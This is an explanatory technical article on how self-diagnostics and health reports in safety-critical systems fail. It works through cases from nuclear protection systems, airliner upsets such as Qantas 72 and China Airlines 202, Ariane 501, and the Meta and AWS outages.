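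The standard has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. Its usual route limits the level according to the safe failure fraction, which is the share of all failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected, rather than setting one diagnostic coverage figure for each level. To qualify for level 3, complex electronics such as microprocessors need a safe failure fraction of at least 99 per cent if one fault can defeat the safety function, 90 per cent if the hardware can tolerate one fault, and 60 per cent if it can tolerate two. A second route uses reliability data from the field, but still requires at least 60 per cent diagnostic coverage for complex components. Under either route, the designer must calculate the probability of failure, and for equipment that relies on proof tests, the calculation includes the time between tests.

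ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, sets separate targets for latent faults. Its single-point fault metric measures how much of the hardware's failure rate is protected against a single fault causing a dangerous failure. Its latent-fault metric covers the faults that are dangerous only in combination with another fault, and measures how far the design avoids leaving them unnoticed. A fault that the driver would notice does not count as latent. The 2018 edition gives these targets for its three highest levels, some of them as recommendations at the lower two:

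| Safety level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| D (highest) | at least 99% | at least 90% |

Meeting these percentages does not by itself make a system safe enough. If 99 per cent of the faults in the running example's computer were covered, it would still have one uncovered fault per million hours. ISO 26262 normally requires a level D design to keep the rate of dangerous random hardware failures below one per hundred million hours. Both standards therefore also limit the probability or rate of failure.

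### Can self-diagnostics replace manual tests in nuclear plants?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now allows self-diagnostics to replace some manual tests of reactor protection systems. These systems shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling when measurements exceed set limits. Plant staff have traditionally tested them at fixed intervals by comparing readings between channels, injecting test signals and exercising the logic.

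On 2 January 2026, the NRC approved a new digital protection system for the two reactors at Limerick in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC (2026), Limerick will be the first operating plant it has authorized to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one. The approval removes requirements for manual channel checks, functional tests, calibrations and logic tests for the functions the new system takes over.

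NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) describes how the new system replaces them by comparing its channels almost continuously and frequently running a test equivalent to the old functional test. In each of the system's independent sections, called divisions, a separate processor checks that a demand to shut down the reactor produces the correct change at the output. Operators can still inject signals and exercise outputs through a maintenance panel.

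Staff must also still calibrate the sensors to confirm that each one responds accurately to known values, which the computer can't do by checking its own electronics. The system's response time remains subject to a surveillance requirement, although a previously approved fixed value may replace measurement for some components.

Most functions at Limerick will need two of four channels to demand action. If the reactor is operating and staff know that one required channel has failed, they generally have 12 hours to set it to "trip", take another specified action or shut down the reactor. Setting a channel to "trip" makes it count as a demand, so only one of the other three needs to respond. An undetected fault doesn't start the 12-hour limit, and the failed channel remains in the vote.

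The case for dropping the manual tests depends mainly on an analysis of failure modes. Westinghouse's *Comments on Draft Safety Evaluation for WCAP-18461* (2020) reproduces the NRC staff's draft review of the method for Common Q, the computer platform later chosen for Limerick. Engineers list the components that a manual test covers and the ways each could fail, then match each failure mode with a diagnostic that would detect it. If a component lacks full diagnostic coverage, the plant must keep the relevant test or create a new one. The list of failure modes is crucial because a failure mode that nobody thought of may have no diagnostic to detect it.

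The draft also addresses failures of the diagnostics themselves. Some automatic functions supervise the diagnostics, but the NRC staff considered human checks necessary as well, such as operator rounds and monthly reports by engineers, because failures of these functions might otherwise go undetected. Westinghouse's *NRC Approves Elimination of Surveillance Testing for Common Q Platform* claims that plants can "fully eliminate surveillance testing". That overstates the change, because the draft would keep some tests and Limerick still requires sensor calibration.

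In February 2026, the NRC also accepted in principle a method for replacing manual tests on a newer Westinghouse platform, ALS v2, before the platform or its self-tests had been fully developed and tested. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation of Topical Report WCAP-18810-P/NP* calls the proposed changes to standard test requirements premature. The NRC asked for a specific system design and operating experience before it does a complete evaluation.

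The NRC attaches several conditions to its acceptance. Developers must finish the self-tests and test them comprehensively, and each plant must show that the self-tests can replace its own manual tests. Two of the platform's circuit boards report faults found on the others, so testing must confirm that a failure of either one puts the system into a safe or known state and alerts the operators. Plants that drop manual tests must also record how their staff confirmed that the automatic ones were working.

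## What happens when a faulty unit reports itself healthy?

The case for dropping manual tests depends on a list of the ways a unit can fail. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 had a failure that no one had listed. Qantas Flight 72 was cruising from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data and inertial units began sending false readings marked as valid. Two minutes later, the flight computers acted on them and pitched the nose down hard enough to throw people against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the accident to this failure combined with a gap in how the flight computers processed the readings.

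### Qantas Flight 72: one unit, two health reports

Each unit has two parts. The air data part uses sensors on the fuselage to work out airspeed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The inertial part tracks the aircraft's attitude and movement with instruments inside the unit. Both parts depend on the same processor module.

The unit reports its health through a code attached to every value it sends, which marks the value as valid or invalid. The flight computers ignore anything marked invalid. When unit 1 went wrong, it correctly marked its inertial data as invalid but kept marking its air data as valid, even though these now contained short bursts of wrong values, or spikes. The ATSB concluded that many of the spikes arose when the processor attached the value of one quantity to the label of another, as if an altitude had been sent as an angle of attack.

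The main events, in Western Australian time, were:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:40:26 | Unit 1 starts sending false values |
| 12:40:28 | The autopilot disconnects, and a stream of cautions and false stall and overspeed warnings begins |
| 12:42:27 | The aircraft pitches down, reaching 8.4 degrees below the horizon |
| about 12:42:29 | Flight computer 1 reports a fault in its elevator control |
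| about 12:42:30 | Flight computer 3 reports a fault |
| 12:45:08 | The aircraft pitches down again, reaching 3.5 degrees |
| about 12:45:10 | Computers 2 and 3 report faults |
| 13:32 | The aircraft lands at Learmonth |

After the first pitch-down, the aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

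### How one bad sensor got past two good ones

Each of the three units has its own angle-of-attack sensor and sends its data to all three primary flight computers. Taking the middle of the three values would have filtered out the spikes, since the other two were still correct.

Airbus had a reason for not using it. Sensor 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way, and a vote would then reject the left-hand one even if it was the most accurate. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and relied on further checks to keep a bad reading out of that average:

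1. Each computer compared every reading with the middle one 25 times a second. If a reading stayed too far away for more than one second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight, without any message to the crew.
2. As soon as sensor 1 or sensor 2 strayed too far from the middle reading, the computer also stopped using current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
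3. When the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computer took one new average of sensors 1 and 2. It did not compare this average with sensor 3 or limit how far the value could jump.
4. The computer then went back to using the current average, with a limit on how quickly the value could change.

These rules handled the faults Airbus expected. A lasting error in sensor 1 exceeded the one-second limit before the 1.2 seconds ran out, so the computer had already rejected the sensor before taking a new value. A single short spike was over by then. But if one spike lasted less than a second and another was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computer could accept the second spike's value.

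Airbus ran simulations and found that this pattern reproduced the recorded elevator movement in the first pitch-down. In simplified form, leaving out the aircraft's own movement, it looks like this:

| Moment | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike starts | false | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| First spike ends, within one second | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
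| 1.2 seconds after the start, second spike present | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| Second spike ends, about 0.4 seconds later | 2.3° | 2.3° | falls gradually from 26° |

Two of the safeguards made matters worse. The limit on how quickly the value could change did not apply to the jump up to 26 degrees, but it slowed the return to the correct value. Averaging also made the false reading more plausible. An input above 30 degrees would have switched off the computers' protection against stalling, which happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The average of 50.6 and 2.3 degrees was below 30, so the protection stayed on and responded to a stall that wasn't happening.

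It moved the elevator 4 degrees nose-down. A separate function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added another 6 degrees. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds.

### The fault reports came from the wrong place

Each primary flight computer has a command lane and a monitor lane, and both received the same false readings. The lanes disagreed only because they sampled the readings at slightly different moments, so their angle-of-attack values jumped and fell back at slightly different times. This disagreement tripped the monitor lane in computer 1, but only after the elevator had moved.

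The resulting fault report identified computer 1, which was working as designed. Control of the elevators passed to computer 2, and computer 3 took over calculating the commands. Computer 3 then reported a fault for much the same reason, and computer 2 took over the calculations too. None of these changes removed unit 1's air data, so computer 2 received the same spikes and commanded the second pitch-down less than three minutes later.

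That second command also tripped the monitors in computers 2 and 3. After all three computers had reported faults, the system switched to a simpler set of flight rules without the stall protection. In the simulation that best matched the second pitch-down, this switch happened while the false value was still present. The switch limited the elevator command to 6 degrees, which helps explain why the second pitch-down was milder.

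The cockpit display showed a fault in the inertial part of unit 1, and later faults in the flight computers, but before either pitch-down it showed nothing that pointed to the air data. The captain noticed that the airspeed and altitude on his own display were fluctuating while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he flew by the steady ones. This was in effect a cross-comparison, but it could not change which data the flight computers used. To prevent the first pitch-down, the crew would have had to switch off the air data part of unit 1, which the ATSB considered unreasonable to expect in the two minutes available. Later in the flight, the crew switched off flight computer 3 at the suggestion of the airline's maintenance staff, but the false warnings continued.

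### What the unit's own tests did

The unit's manufacturer had estimated that its built-in tests would detect 93.5 per cent of all failures and 98.5 per cent of those in the processor module. Several tests came close to this fault:

- A range test looked for impossible values, but it ran before the point at which the values went wrong. Most of the spikes would have passed it anyway.
- A dummy value, sent out and read back, tested the output circuits. The ATSB thinks that this test probably did detect a problem. If so, it sent only a maintenance message, which did not trigger a caution in the cockpit.
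- A comparison with the angle of attack from the other two units ran only during take-off.
- Another test compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. It needed valid inertial data, and the unit had marked its inertial data as invalid.

In the last case, a correct fault report about one half of the unit disabled a check on the other half. Even if that check had run, it would only have produced another maintenance message.

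The unit had behaved this way before, on 12 September 2006, when it gave the crew of the same aircraft a stream of spurious messages. The crew switched off its air data part after half an hour, when they noticed a fault light flickering. Ground staff realigned the unit and ran a system test, which found nothing wrong, and the unit went back into service. The ATSB judged this reasonable, since the 2006 fault had not affected the flight controls. But restarting the unit cleared the failure, so a test run afterwards was very unlikely to find it.

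### A repair that opened a gap

Airbus added the feature that holds old values for 1.2 seconds after a test flight of an A340, the A330's four-engined sister, in December 1991. The original algorithm, carried over from the A320, did not have it. On that flight, the two right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct left-hand one. Airbus chose 1.2 seconds as the longest time the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. After that, the algorithm required a current reading.

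The safety assessment of the new version covered the danger of a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract. It listed only one cause, two units sending false readings at the same time, and put the probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus told the investigators that it had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them. It knew that spikes occurred, but had seen only a few on any one flight. The unit manufacturer's analysis of failure modes didn't include repeated spikes that the unit failed to detect.

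The accident was the only known case of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. According to the ATSB, that was within the range that certification rules allowed for a hazardous rather than catastrophic event. Airbus had set a stricter target of one in a billion per flight hour. If the design had met that target exactly, the chance of at least one such event in 28 million hours would have been about 3 per cent. One event is too few to establish a rate, but it suggests that the assessment was too optimistic because it left out the sequence of events that led to the accident.

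Investigators never found out what triggered the failure in unit 1. They judged a software bug, a lasting hardware fault and electromagnetic interference unlikely. They could not confirm or rule out that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck one of the chips.

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off the affected unit. On 27 December 2008, a different unit failed in the same way on another Qantas A330. The crew switched off the unit's air data part after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus then changed the flight computers' software. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes an interim version, installed across the Qantas A330 fleet by November 2009. This version still averaged sensors 1 and 2, but it no longer held old values for 1.2 seconds, and it monitored the readings in additional ways. The unit's manufacturer also modified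 the unit's built-in tests to make them more likely to detect this failure. The change to the flight computers matters more, because it protects the aircraft even when those tests miss the fault.

### Malaysia Airlines 9M-MRG: a failed sensor comes back

The unit on the A330 did not mark its false air data as invalid. In an upset on a Boeing 777 three years earlier, the unit had correctly detected a failed part but then started using it again. The aircraft, registered 9M-MRG, was climbing out of Perth for Kuala Lumpur on 1 August 2005. ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the fault back more than four years.

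The 777 has one main air data and inertial unit, which contains six accelerometers, six gyroscopes and four processors, including spares. If one part fails, the software is supposed to exclude it and carry on with the rest, so airlines can keep flying and postpone the repair. A separate backup unit has its own accelerometers and gyroscopes.

Accelerometer 5 failed on 13 June 2001. Accelerometers of this type usually put out a zero when they fail, but this one put out a high value. The unit excluded it and recorded an "internal failure" message for maintenance staff. Pilots did not see such messages, and the rules did not require the airline to replace the unit. Boeing told the investigators that airlines decide whether to replace a unit "on an economic basis, not a safety basis".

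One of the processors failed in November 2004, and a gyroscope failed in May 2005. Neither failure added a new message, because an earlier failure had already triggered the same general message. The health report was accurate throughout, but it was the same for a unit with one failed part as for a unit with three.

The dangerous error was in the software that decided which accelerometers to use. A computer's memory held a record that accelerometer 5 had failed, but the unit's software did not check that record when it started up. So each time the unit restarted after the aircraft's electrical system shut down, the software no longer recognized accelerometer 5 as failed. This had no visible effect until accelerometer 6 also failed, about 18 minutes after take-off from Perth. The software correctly excluded accelerometer 6, but in doing so it brought accelerometer 5 back into the calculation.

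In a fraction of a second, the recorded vertical acceleration went from its normal value of about +1 g to −2.3 g, but the unit did not mark the data as invalid. The autopilot pitched the nose up to almost 18 degrees, and the aircraft climbed nearly 5,000 feet while its speed fell from about 270 knots to 158. The speed display showed the aircraft close to its maximum speed and its stalling speed at the same time. The captain disconnected the autopilot, lowered the nose and returned to Perth. Attempts to use the autopilot again led to more unwanted movements. Nobody was injured.

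The unit's navigation outputs also depend on acceleration, but they remained correct, so the unit still had good data. The error affected only the data for the flight controls, and comparing the two sets could have exposed it.

### The check that Boeing almost removed

The 777's primary flight computer reduced the effect of the false readings by comparing acceleration from the main unit with acceleration from the backup unit and selecting a middle value. Designers had added this function in case the main unit sent abnormal data. Their later analysis and tests indicated that this could not happen, so the function seemed unnecessary. Boeing kept it anyway, and the ATSB credits it with preventing a more severe upset.

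This protection depended on the backup unit, but the rules at the time allowed a 777 to depart with that unit out of order. Eight days after the upset, Boeing advised airlines against doing so.

Tests had missed the error because none reproduced the whole sequence. An accelerometer had to fail with a high output, the unit had to restart, and a second accelerometer had to fail while the first was still producing its high output. Two accelerometers had failed in each of four other units of the same type, with no reports of false output.

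The software's history also made the error harder to find. Every version contained the error, but other functions in version 03 happened to suppress its effect. Version 04, released in December 1998, changed those functions to make workshop repairs easier, which exposed the error again. On 29 August 2005, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to go back to version 03. The manufacturer later corrected the error in version 08 and tested the correction by making several parts fail, then switching the unit off and on.

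777 pilots had no checklist for unreliable airspeed because the plane's designers had expected the unit's redundancy to prevent the problem. Boeing added one in December 2006.

A reliability calculation would have counted the 2001 failure as covered. But coverage usually describes how a system handles a fault when it first occurs, and the 777's unit also had to keep the failed part excluded through every restart until the repair. The spare parts hid the first failure so well that the airline could leave it in place for four years. Engineers call this effect failure masking, and *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* examines it through this event.

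### JetBlue Flight 1230: a computer under suspicion

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 operating JetBlue Flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. Twenty-two people suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The suspected cause was one of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers, which calculate and send the commands for those surfaces.

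The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive on 28 November after an aircraft had a brief and limited loss of altitude while the autopilot stayed engaged. Airbus's preliminary assessment had identified a computer malfunction as a possible contributing factor. Airlines had to replace or modify computers running software version L104 before the affected aircraft carried passengers again. The agency warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. The FAA issued a matching directive. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need.

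The European directive does not state whether the computer flagged a fault before the elevator moved, after it moved, or not at all. If the computer reported itself healthy while it was sending a false command, the case resembles the other two. If it detected the fault but the system responded too slowly, the weakness was in the recovery. Some press reports claimed that a second computer should have taken over but did not, which is unconfirmed. The US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation, and its findings on the sequence of events would carry more weight than Airbus's preliminary assessment.

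Regulators acted before they had a full explanation. For most of the affected aircraft, the immediate remedy was to go back to an earlier version of the software, as on the 777.

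## What happens when healthy units report themselves faulty?

The flight computers on Qantas Flight 72 also reported faults they did not have. This did little harm at cruising altitude, where the aircraft could fly adequately under simpler flight control laws. On 14 June 2020, false fault reports caused another A330 to lose all three primary flight computers about four seconds after it touched down on a wet runway, when it needed them to help it stop.

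### China Airlines Flight 202: three computers in four seconds

Flight 202 was arriving at Taipei's Songshan airport from Shanghai, in rain and with a tailwind. The Aviation Safety Network (ASN) database lists 76 passengers and 11 crew. AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020, all primary computers* (2021) reproduces the Taiwanese investigators' findings and timeline. During the descent, the crew calculated that the aircraft would stop with 362 feet of runway to spare if they set the automatic brakes to "low". As the weather worsened, the captain had them set to "medium".

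The aircraft touched down at 17:46:54 with a ground speed of 147 knots. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway, started to rise. About four seconds later, the flight recorder registered faults in all three primary computers, and the spoilers retracted. The co-pilot called "reverse", but the thrust reversers did not deploy. The captain asked twice whether the automatic brakes were on, and the co-pilot said they were not. At 17:47:04, the captain pressed the brake pedals fully, and about four seconds later he asked the co-pilot to press them too. The aircraft stopped at 17:47:36, about 30 feet before the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt.

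Six seconds passed between the computer faults and full manual braking. At about 140 knots, an aircraft covers some 240 feet each second, so one more second of delay would have used up far more than the 30 feet of runway that remained. The investigators concluded that the aircraft could have overrun the runway if other factors, such as a long landing, had also increased the stopping distance. The calculated margin was 172 feet, even with all three computers lost. The investigators suggest that the tailwind, the state of the runway and the manual braking may explain why the actual margin was smaller.

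The pilots could still steer, because the elevators, ailerons and rudder kept working under the simplest set of flight rules. What they lost were three aids to stopping, each of which depended on the primary computers in its own way:

| Function | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | any one of the three primary computers |
| Automatic brakes | at least two of the three to arm them |
| Thrust reversers | an unlocking signal from computer 1 or computer 3 |

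The spoilers could survive the failure of any two computers, and the reversers could survive the failure of computer 2 and one other. This kind of arrangement doesn't help when all three computers disconnect.

### How two healthy lanes came to disagree

Each primary computer is a command/monitor pair, so it disconnects itself when its two lanes differ by too much. The lanes do not read their inputs at exactly the same time. If, to use invented figures, each lane reads its inputs every 40 milliseconds by its own clock, and the clocks differ by ten parts in a million, the offset between the readings drifts through the full 40 milliseconds in a little over an hour. The same two lanes can therefore read their inputs almost simultaneously on one landing and many milliseconds apart on the next.

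This usually matters little, because a rudder order changes very little in a few hundredths of a second. At touchdown, however, the computers switch from their rules for controlling the aircraft in the air to their rules for the ground, and the two sets of rules can turn the same pedal position into different rudder orders. Suppose a certain pedal position calls for 4 degrees of rudder in the air and 10 on the ground. While one lane has switched and the other hasn't, their orders differ by 6 degrees, although each is correct for the inputs its lane has read.

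The investigators found that the lanes in computer 1 were far out of sync at touchdown and that the captain's pedal inputs pushed the difference between their rudder orders past the threshold. The main landing gear also alternated between "air" and "ground" for half a second or more after first contact. The lanes may therefore have had more than one change to disagree about, though the investigators do not list this as a cause.

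Computer 1 disconnected first. Control passed to computer 2 and then to computer 3. Their lanes were also far out of sync, and both disconnected too. A handover protects an aircraft when the first computer is broken, because the next one doesn't share the broken part, but here the handover only exposed the next computer to the same touchdown and pedal inputs.

A workshop later examined computer 1 and found no fault. The computer's built-in test had recorded a code for a lane comparison trip, which differs from the code for a hardware fault. The distinction was useful to the investigators, but it did not prevent the computer from disconnecting on the runway.

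### Do the fixes remove the cause?

The first measures were for pilots. In a bulletin dated 24 June 2020, the Taiwanese regulator told A330 operators to consider how a wet runway affects deceleration, FlightGlobal reported. According to AeroInside's summary, crews were to calculate the required landing distance for a wet runway in advance, consider another airport if the margin was small, and brake manually at once if the automatic brakes failed.

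Airbus then changed the computers' software. According to the investigators' final report, the changes were meant to reduce the timing difference between the lanes in processing the air/ground signal, make the rudder comparison more tolerant during the switch, and keep a trip in one computer from causing the others to trip. Some aircraft had to wait several years. Under EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0208* (2025), airlines have 12 months from 8 October 2025 to install a new version of the primary computers. It covers certain A330-941s, a newer model than the A330-302 that flew as Flight 202. The directive doesn't name the flight, but it describes the same triple failure at touchdown and root cause.

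Kevin Driscoll, a Honeywell engineer who has published on Byzantine faults in aircraft, considers fixes of this type inadequate. In *A real-world Byzantine failure*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Driscoll (2021) argues that they make a recurrence less likely by an amount nobody can measure and leave the underlying problem in place. He was replying to a message of the same title in which Daniels (2021) called the incident an instance of the Byzantine generals problem, since the two lanes read different values and so disagreed.

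The label "Byzantine" fits in that the same pedal and landing gear signals looked different to two observers, but nothing in the aircraft was broken. The proof that four computers are necessary concerns reaching agreement when a participant is faulty, and a command/monitor pair can simply shut down if one of its lanes is really faulty. To avoid a false trip, two healthy lanes only need to calculate from the same inputs. One could send its readings to the other, which would check that they were close to its own and then use them. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, goes further and claims that the solution published by Lamport and colleagues would have avoided the incident.

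To exchange inputs, the lanes need extra communication and some way to agree on which reading belongs to which cycle. Driscoll, who helped design the Boeing 777's cockpit system, mentions that the plane's flight controls have a less provable form of protection than that system, because their designers discovered the problem too late and had too little network capacity left for a full exchange. Sharing inputs also makes the lanes less independent. On Qantas Flight 72, both lanes received the same false angle of attack and disagreed only because their timing differed.

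Driscoll's point about measurement is hard to answer, although his message contains no calculation and predates the European directive by four years. Airbus found no other triple failure at touchdown in 8.7 million flights by A330s and A340s with electrically controlled rudders. The fleet would have to complete about 260 million flights without another such failure to show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new software had made these events ten times rarer than one in 8.7 million. That is thirty times as many flights as it had completed up to April 2020. Confidence in the fix therefore has to come from analysing the design, which would be much easier if the lanes could never calculate from different inputs.

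### AFTI/F-16: channels that failed one another

The same difficulty had appeared in the 1980s on the AFTI/F-16, an experimental version of the American fighter with three digital flight control channels and a simpler analog backup. *Design for Validation* explains that its developers left the channels unsynchronised because they believed synchronisation would make them more vulnerable to a single burst of electromagnetic interference or a lightning strike. This choice greatly complicated the rest of the system.

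The channels sampled the sensors at different times, so three healthy channels could calculate noticeably different commands during a sharp manoeuvre. The engineers first set the failure threshold at 15 per cent of a control surface's full range, and a difference had to last for four calculation cycles, about 62 milliseconds, to count as a failure. This still caused trouble in manoeuvres, so they made the threshold increase with the speed of the surface. If the surface had moved by 5 per cent of its range in the previous cycle, the threshold rose to 20 per cent.

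A threshold that wide lets real faults through. On the horizontal tail, 15 per cent was 3.75 degrees, and at low altitude and high speed a sudden error of that size could change the aircraft's vertical acceleration by more than 3 g. On one flight, the aircraft went out of control for about three seconds because of a mistake in its control rules. The wide threshold also let through an incorrect reading from an air data probe that had lost its clean airflow, and the channels followed different paths through their programs. Later analysis showed that this could have caused the entire digital system to fail in several parts of the aircraft's operating range.

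Even the wide thresholds did not prevent false fault reports. On test flight 44, the differences in timing and some sensor noise led each of the AFTI/F-16's three channels to declare the others failed, although no hardware had failed. In the ring of three computers described earlier, a result of 1 from every tester proves that at least two units are faulty only if working testers are never wrong, which was not true on this flight.

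The designers had not expected two channels to fail at once, so the logic did not select the analog backup. The pilot flew home on a single digital channel. *Design for Validation* attributes many of the problems found in the flight tests to unexpected interactions between the unsynchronised channels and the system that managed their redundancy.

### Ariane 501: a rule meant for broken hardware

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its two inertial units failed because they worked alike, so closer synchronisation would not have saved the rocket. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of the inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, describes the sequence of events.

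Ariane 5 carried two identical units to measure its attitude and movement, one active and one running as a hot spare. Both ran software from the earlier Ariane 4. Part of that software aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for a while into the flight so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown halted late. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the function stayed in the software.

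One of its steps converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven conversions that might overflow. They left three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent and partly because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number no longer fitted.

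The steps that followed took a fraction of a second:

1. The conversion failed in the spare unit and raised a software exception, the signal that a program gives when it meets an operation it can't complete. The specification required a unit to report a failure after any exception and stop its processor, so the spare shut down.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit reached the same conversion with nearly the same number and also shut down.
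3. The main computer could not switch to the spare, because the spare had already gone.
4. The active unit now transmitted a diagnostic pattern, meant for engineers. The main computer interpreted it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned sharply into the airflow, the aerodynamic forces tore its boosters away, and it destroyed itself as designed.

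These units were not entirely healthy, since their software contained a design error. But neither unit had a hardware fault, and the error was in the alignment function, which no longer mattered. A report that this function had failed would have been correct and harmless, but the specification had no such report and treated any exception as a failure of the whole unit.

The board traced this rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down one unit and using the other is sensible if a chip breaks, but a software fault will be present in both units. The board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data, and suggested that the units could have kept supplying estimates of the rocket's attitude.

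That recommendation is not right for every system. On Qantas Flight 72, a unit that kept sending data caused the accident. Whether a unit should keep sending doubtful data depends on what other sources the receiving computer has. The Ariane computer had no other source of attitude, so a doubtful estimate would have been better than none, provided the unit marked it as doubtful. The A330 had two other units that were working properly, so it would have been better off without data from the third.

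### Meta, October 2021: name servers that withdrew themselves

Large computing services use health reports in much the same way, but with thousands of units instead of three. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's head of infrastructure, explained the cause the next day in *More details about the October 4 outage*.

During routine maintenance, an engineer issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. An auditing tool should have stopped the command but failed because of a bug.

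The company's name servers then made the failure worse. A name server translates an address such as facebook.com into the numerical address that computers use to connect. Facebook kept its name servers in many smaller sites around the world, and each site announced to the rest of the internet how to reach them. If a site lost contact with the data centres, its servers withdrew the announcement. This rule works well when one site has a broken link, because users then reach a working site instead. With the backbone gone, every site lost contact at once and withdrew its announcement, so nobody could reach the name servers even though they were still running.

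Leaving the announcements in place would not have kept Facebook online, since the data centres were cut off anyway. But losing the name servers helped prolong the outage, because it disabled many of the internal tools that engineers would normally have used to investigate and repair the fault. The company had to send people to the data centres, where physical security and hardened equipment slowed them down.

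Each site's report was also true in the narrow sense that the site had lost its connection to the data centres. The rule was based on the mistaken inference that another site would do better.

### Amazon, October 2025: health checks that removed working capacity

On 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services, which rents computing capacity to other companies, removed working equipment from service because of false fault reports. The company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) traces the trouble to late the previous evening, Pacific time, when two automated processes interfered with each other and left an important database service with an empty address record. Amazon repaired the record within three hours, but the failure had disrupted the system that starts new virtual servers, and a backlog of network settings built up.

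The load balancers, which spread incoming connections over many machines, were affected next. At Amazon, a separate subsystem regularly tests those machines and the balancers' own nodes, and takes out of service any that fail. That morning, the subsystem began running tests from new virtual servers before their network settings had arrived. Some healthy machines failed their tests because the servers testing them could not communicate properly.

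The test results then alternated, so a machine left service when it failed one test and returned when it passed the next. This switching put more load on the testing subsystem and slowed it down. The delays triggered another automatic safeguard, which moves traffic away from an entire availability zone (a group of data centres within the region). Customers whose remaining machines couldn't carry the traffic saw connection errors.

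Amazon's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, more than an hour after the errors began. At 9:36, engineers switched off automatic removal, which returned all the healthy machines to service and resolved the errors. They switched it back on at 14:09, once the rest of the system had recovered.

In this case the reports came from a single subsystem outside the machines, so a fault inside a machine could not have corrupted them. But that subsystem had its own failure mode, and because it tested so many machines, its errors were widespread.

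### Why identical units fail the same test together

Redundancy calculations usually multiply the probabilities of separate failures. The earlier formula gave the chance of running out of *n* computers as about (λT)^*n*, which is tiny because each computer has to develop its own fault. But a healthy computer can report itself faulty when its check handles a situation badly, and identical computers with identical checks meet that situation together.

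An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose that on one landing in 10,000 the pilot presses the pedals hard just as the aircraft switches to its ground rules. Suppose also that each computer's lanes are far enough out of step on one landing in ten, independently of the other computers, and that a computer disconnects only when both conditions hold.

- Computer 1 disconnects on one landing in 100,000.
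- If the three computers failed independently, all three would disconnect on one landing in 10¹⁵ (a million billion).
- In fact, a landing on which computer 1 disconnects already includes the hard pedal input. Computers 2 and 3 then only need to be out of step, and the chance of that is one in a hundred. All three disconnect on one landing in ten million.

Simply multiplying the failure probabilities gives a result that is wrong by a factor of a hundred million. Ariane's units had no independence at all, because both ran the same program on almost the same numbers, so once one had shut down, the other was practically certain to follow.

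If one computer out of three reports a fault, a broken computer is a reasonable explanation, but if all three report the same fault within a second, a shared cause is far more likely than three separate breakdowns. The selection logic on Flight 202 treated the third report like the first, although by then there was good reason to suspect the check itself.

But a shared cause can also be harmful. A programming error could make three computers calculate the same wrong rudder order, or a power surge could damage all of them. Simultaneous fault reports show that the cause is shared, but not whether the units still work.

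### Limiting how many units a check may remove

The usual remedy in computing is to cap automatic removal. After the October outage, Amazon said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause it to abandon a zone. Some older tools already had a cap, such as the "panic threshold" in Envoy, a widely used open-source program for distributing traffic. By default, if fewer than half the machines in a group count as healthy, Envoy ignores the health reports and sends traffic to every machine in the group. David Yanacek, an Amazon engineer, describes a similar rule in *Implementing health checks*. The load balancer stops sending traffic to a single server that fails its check, but if all the servers fail at once, it "fails open" and uses every server.

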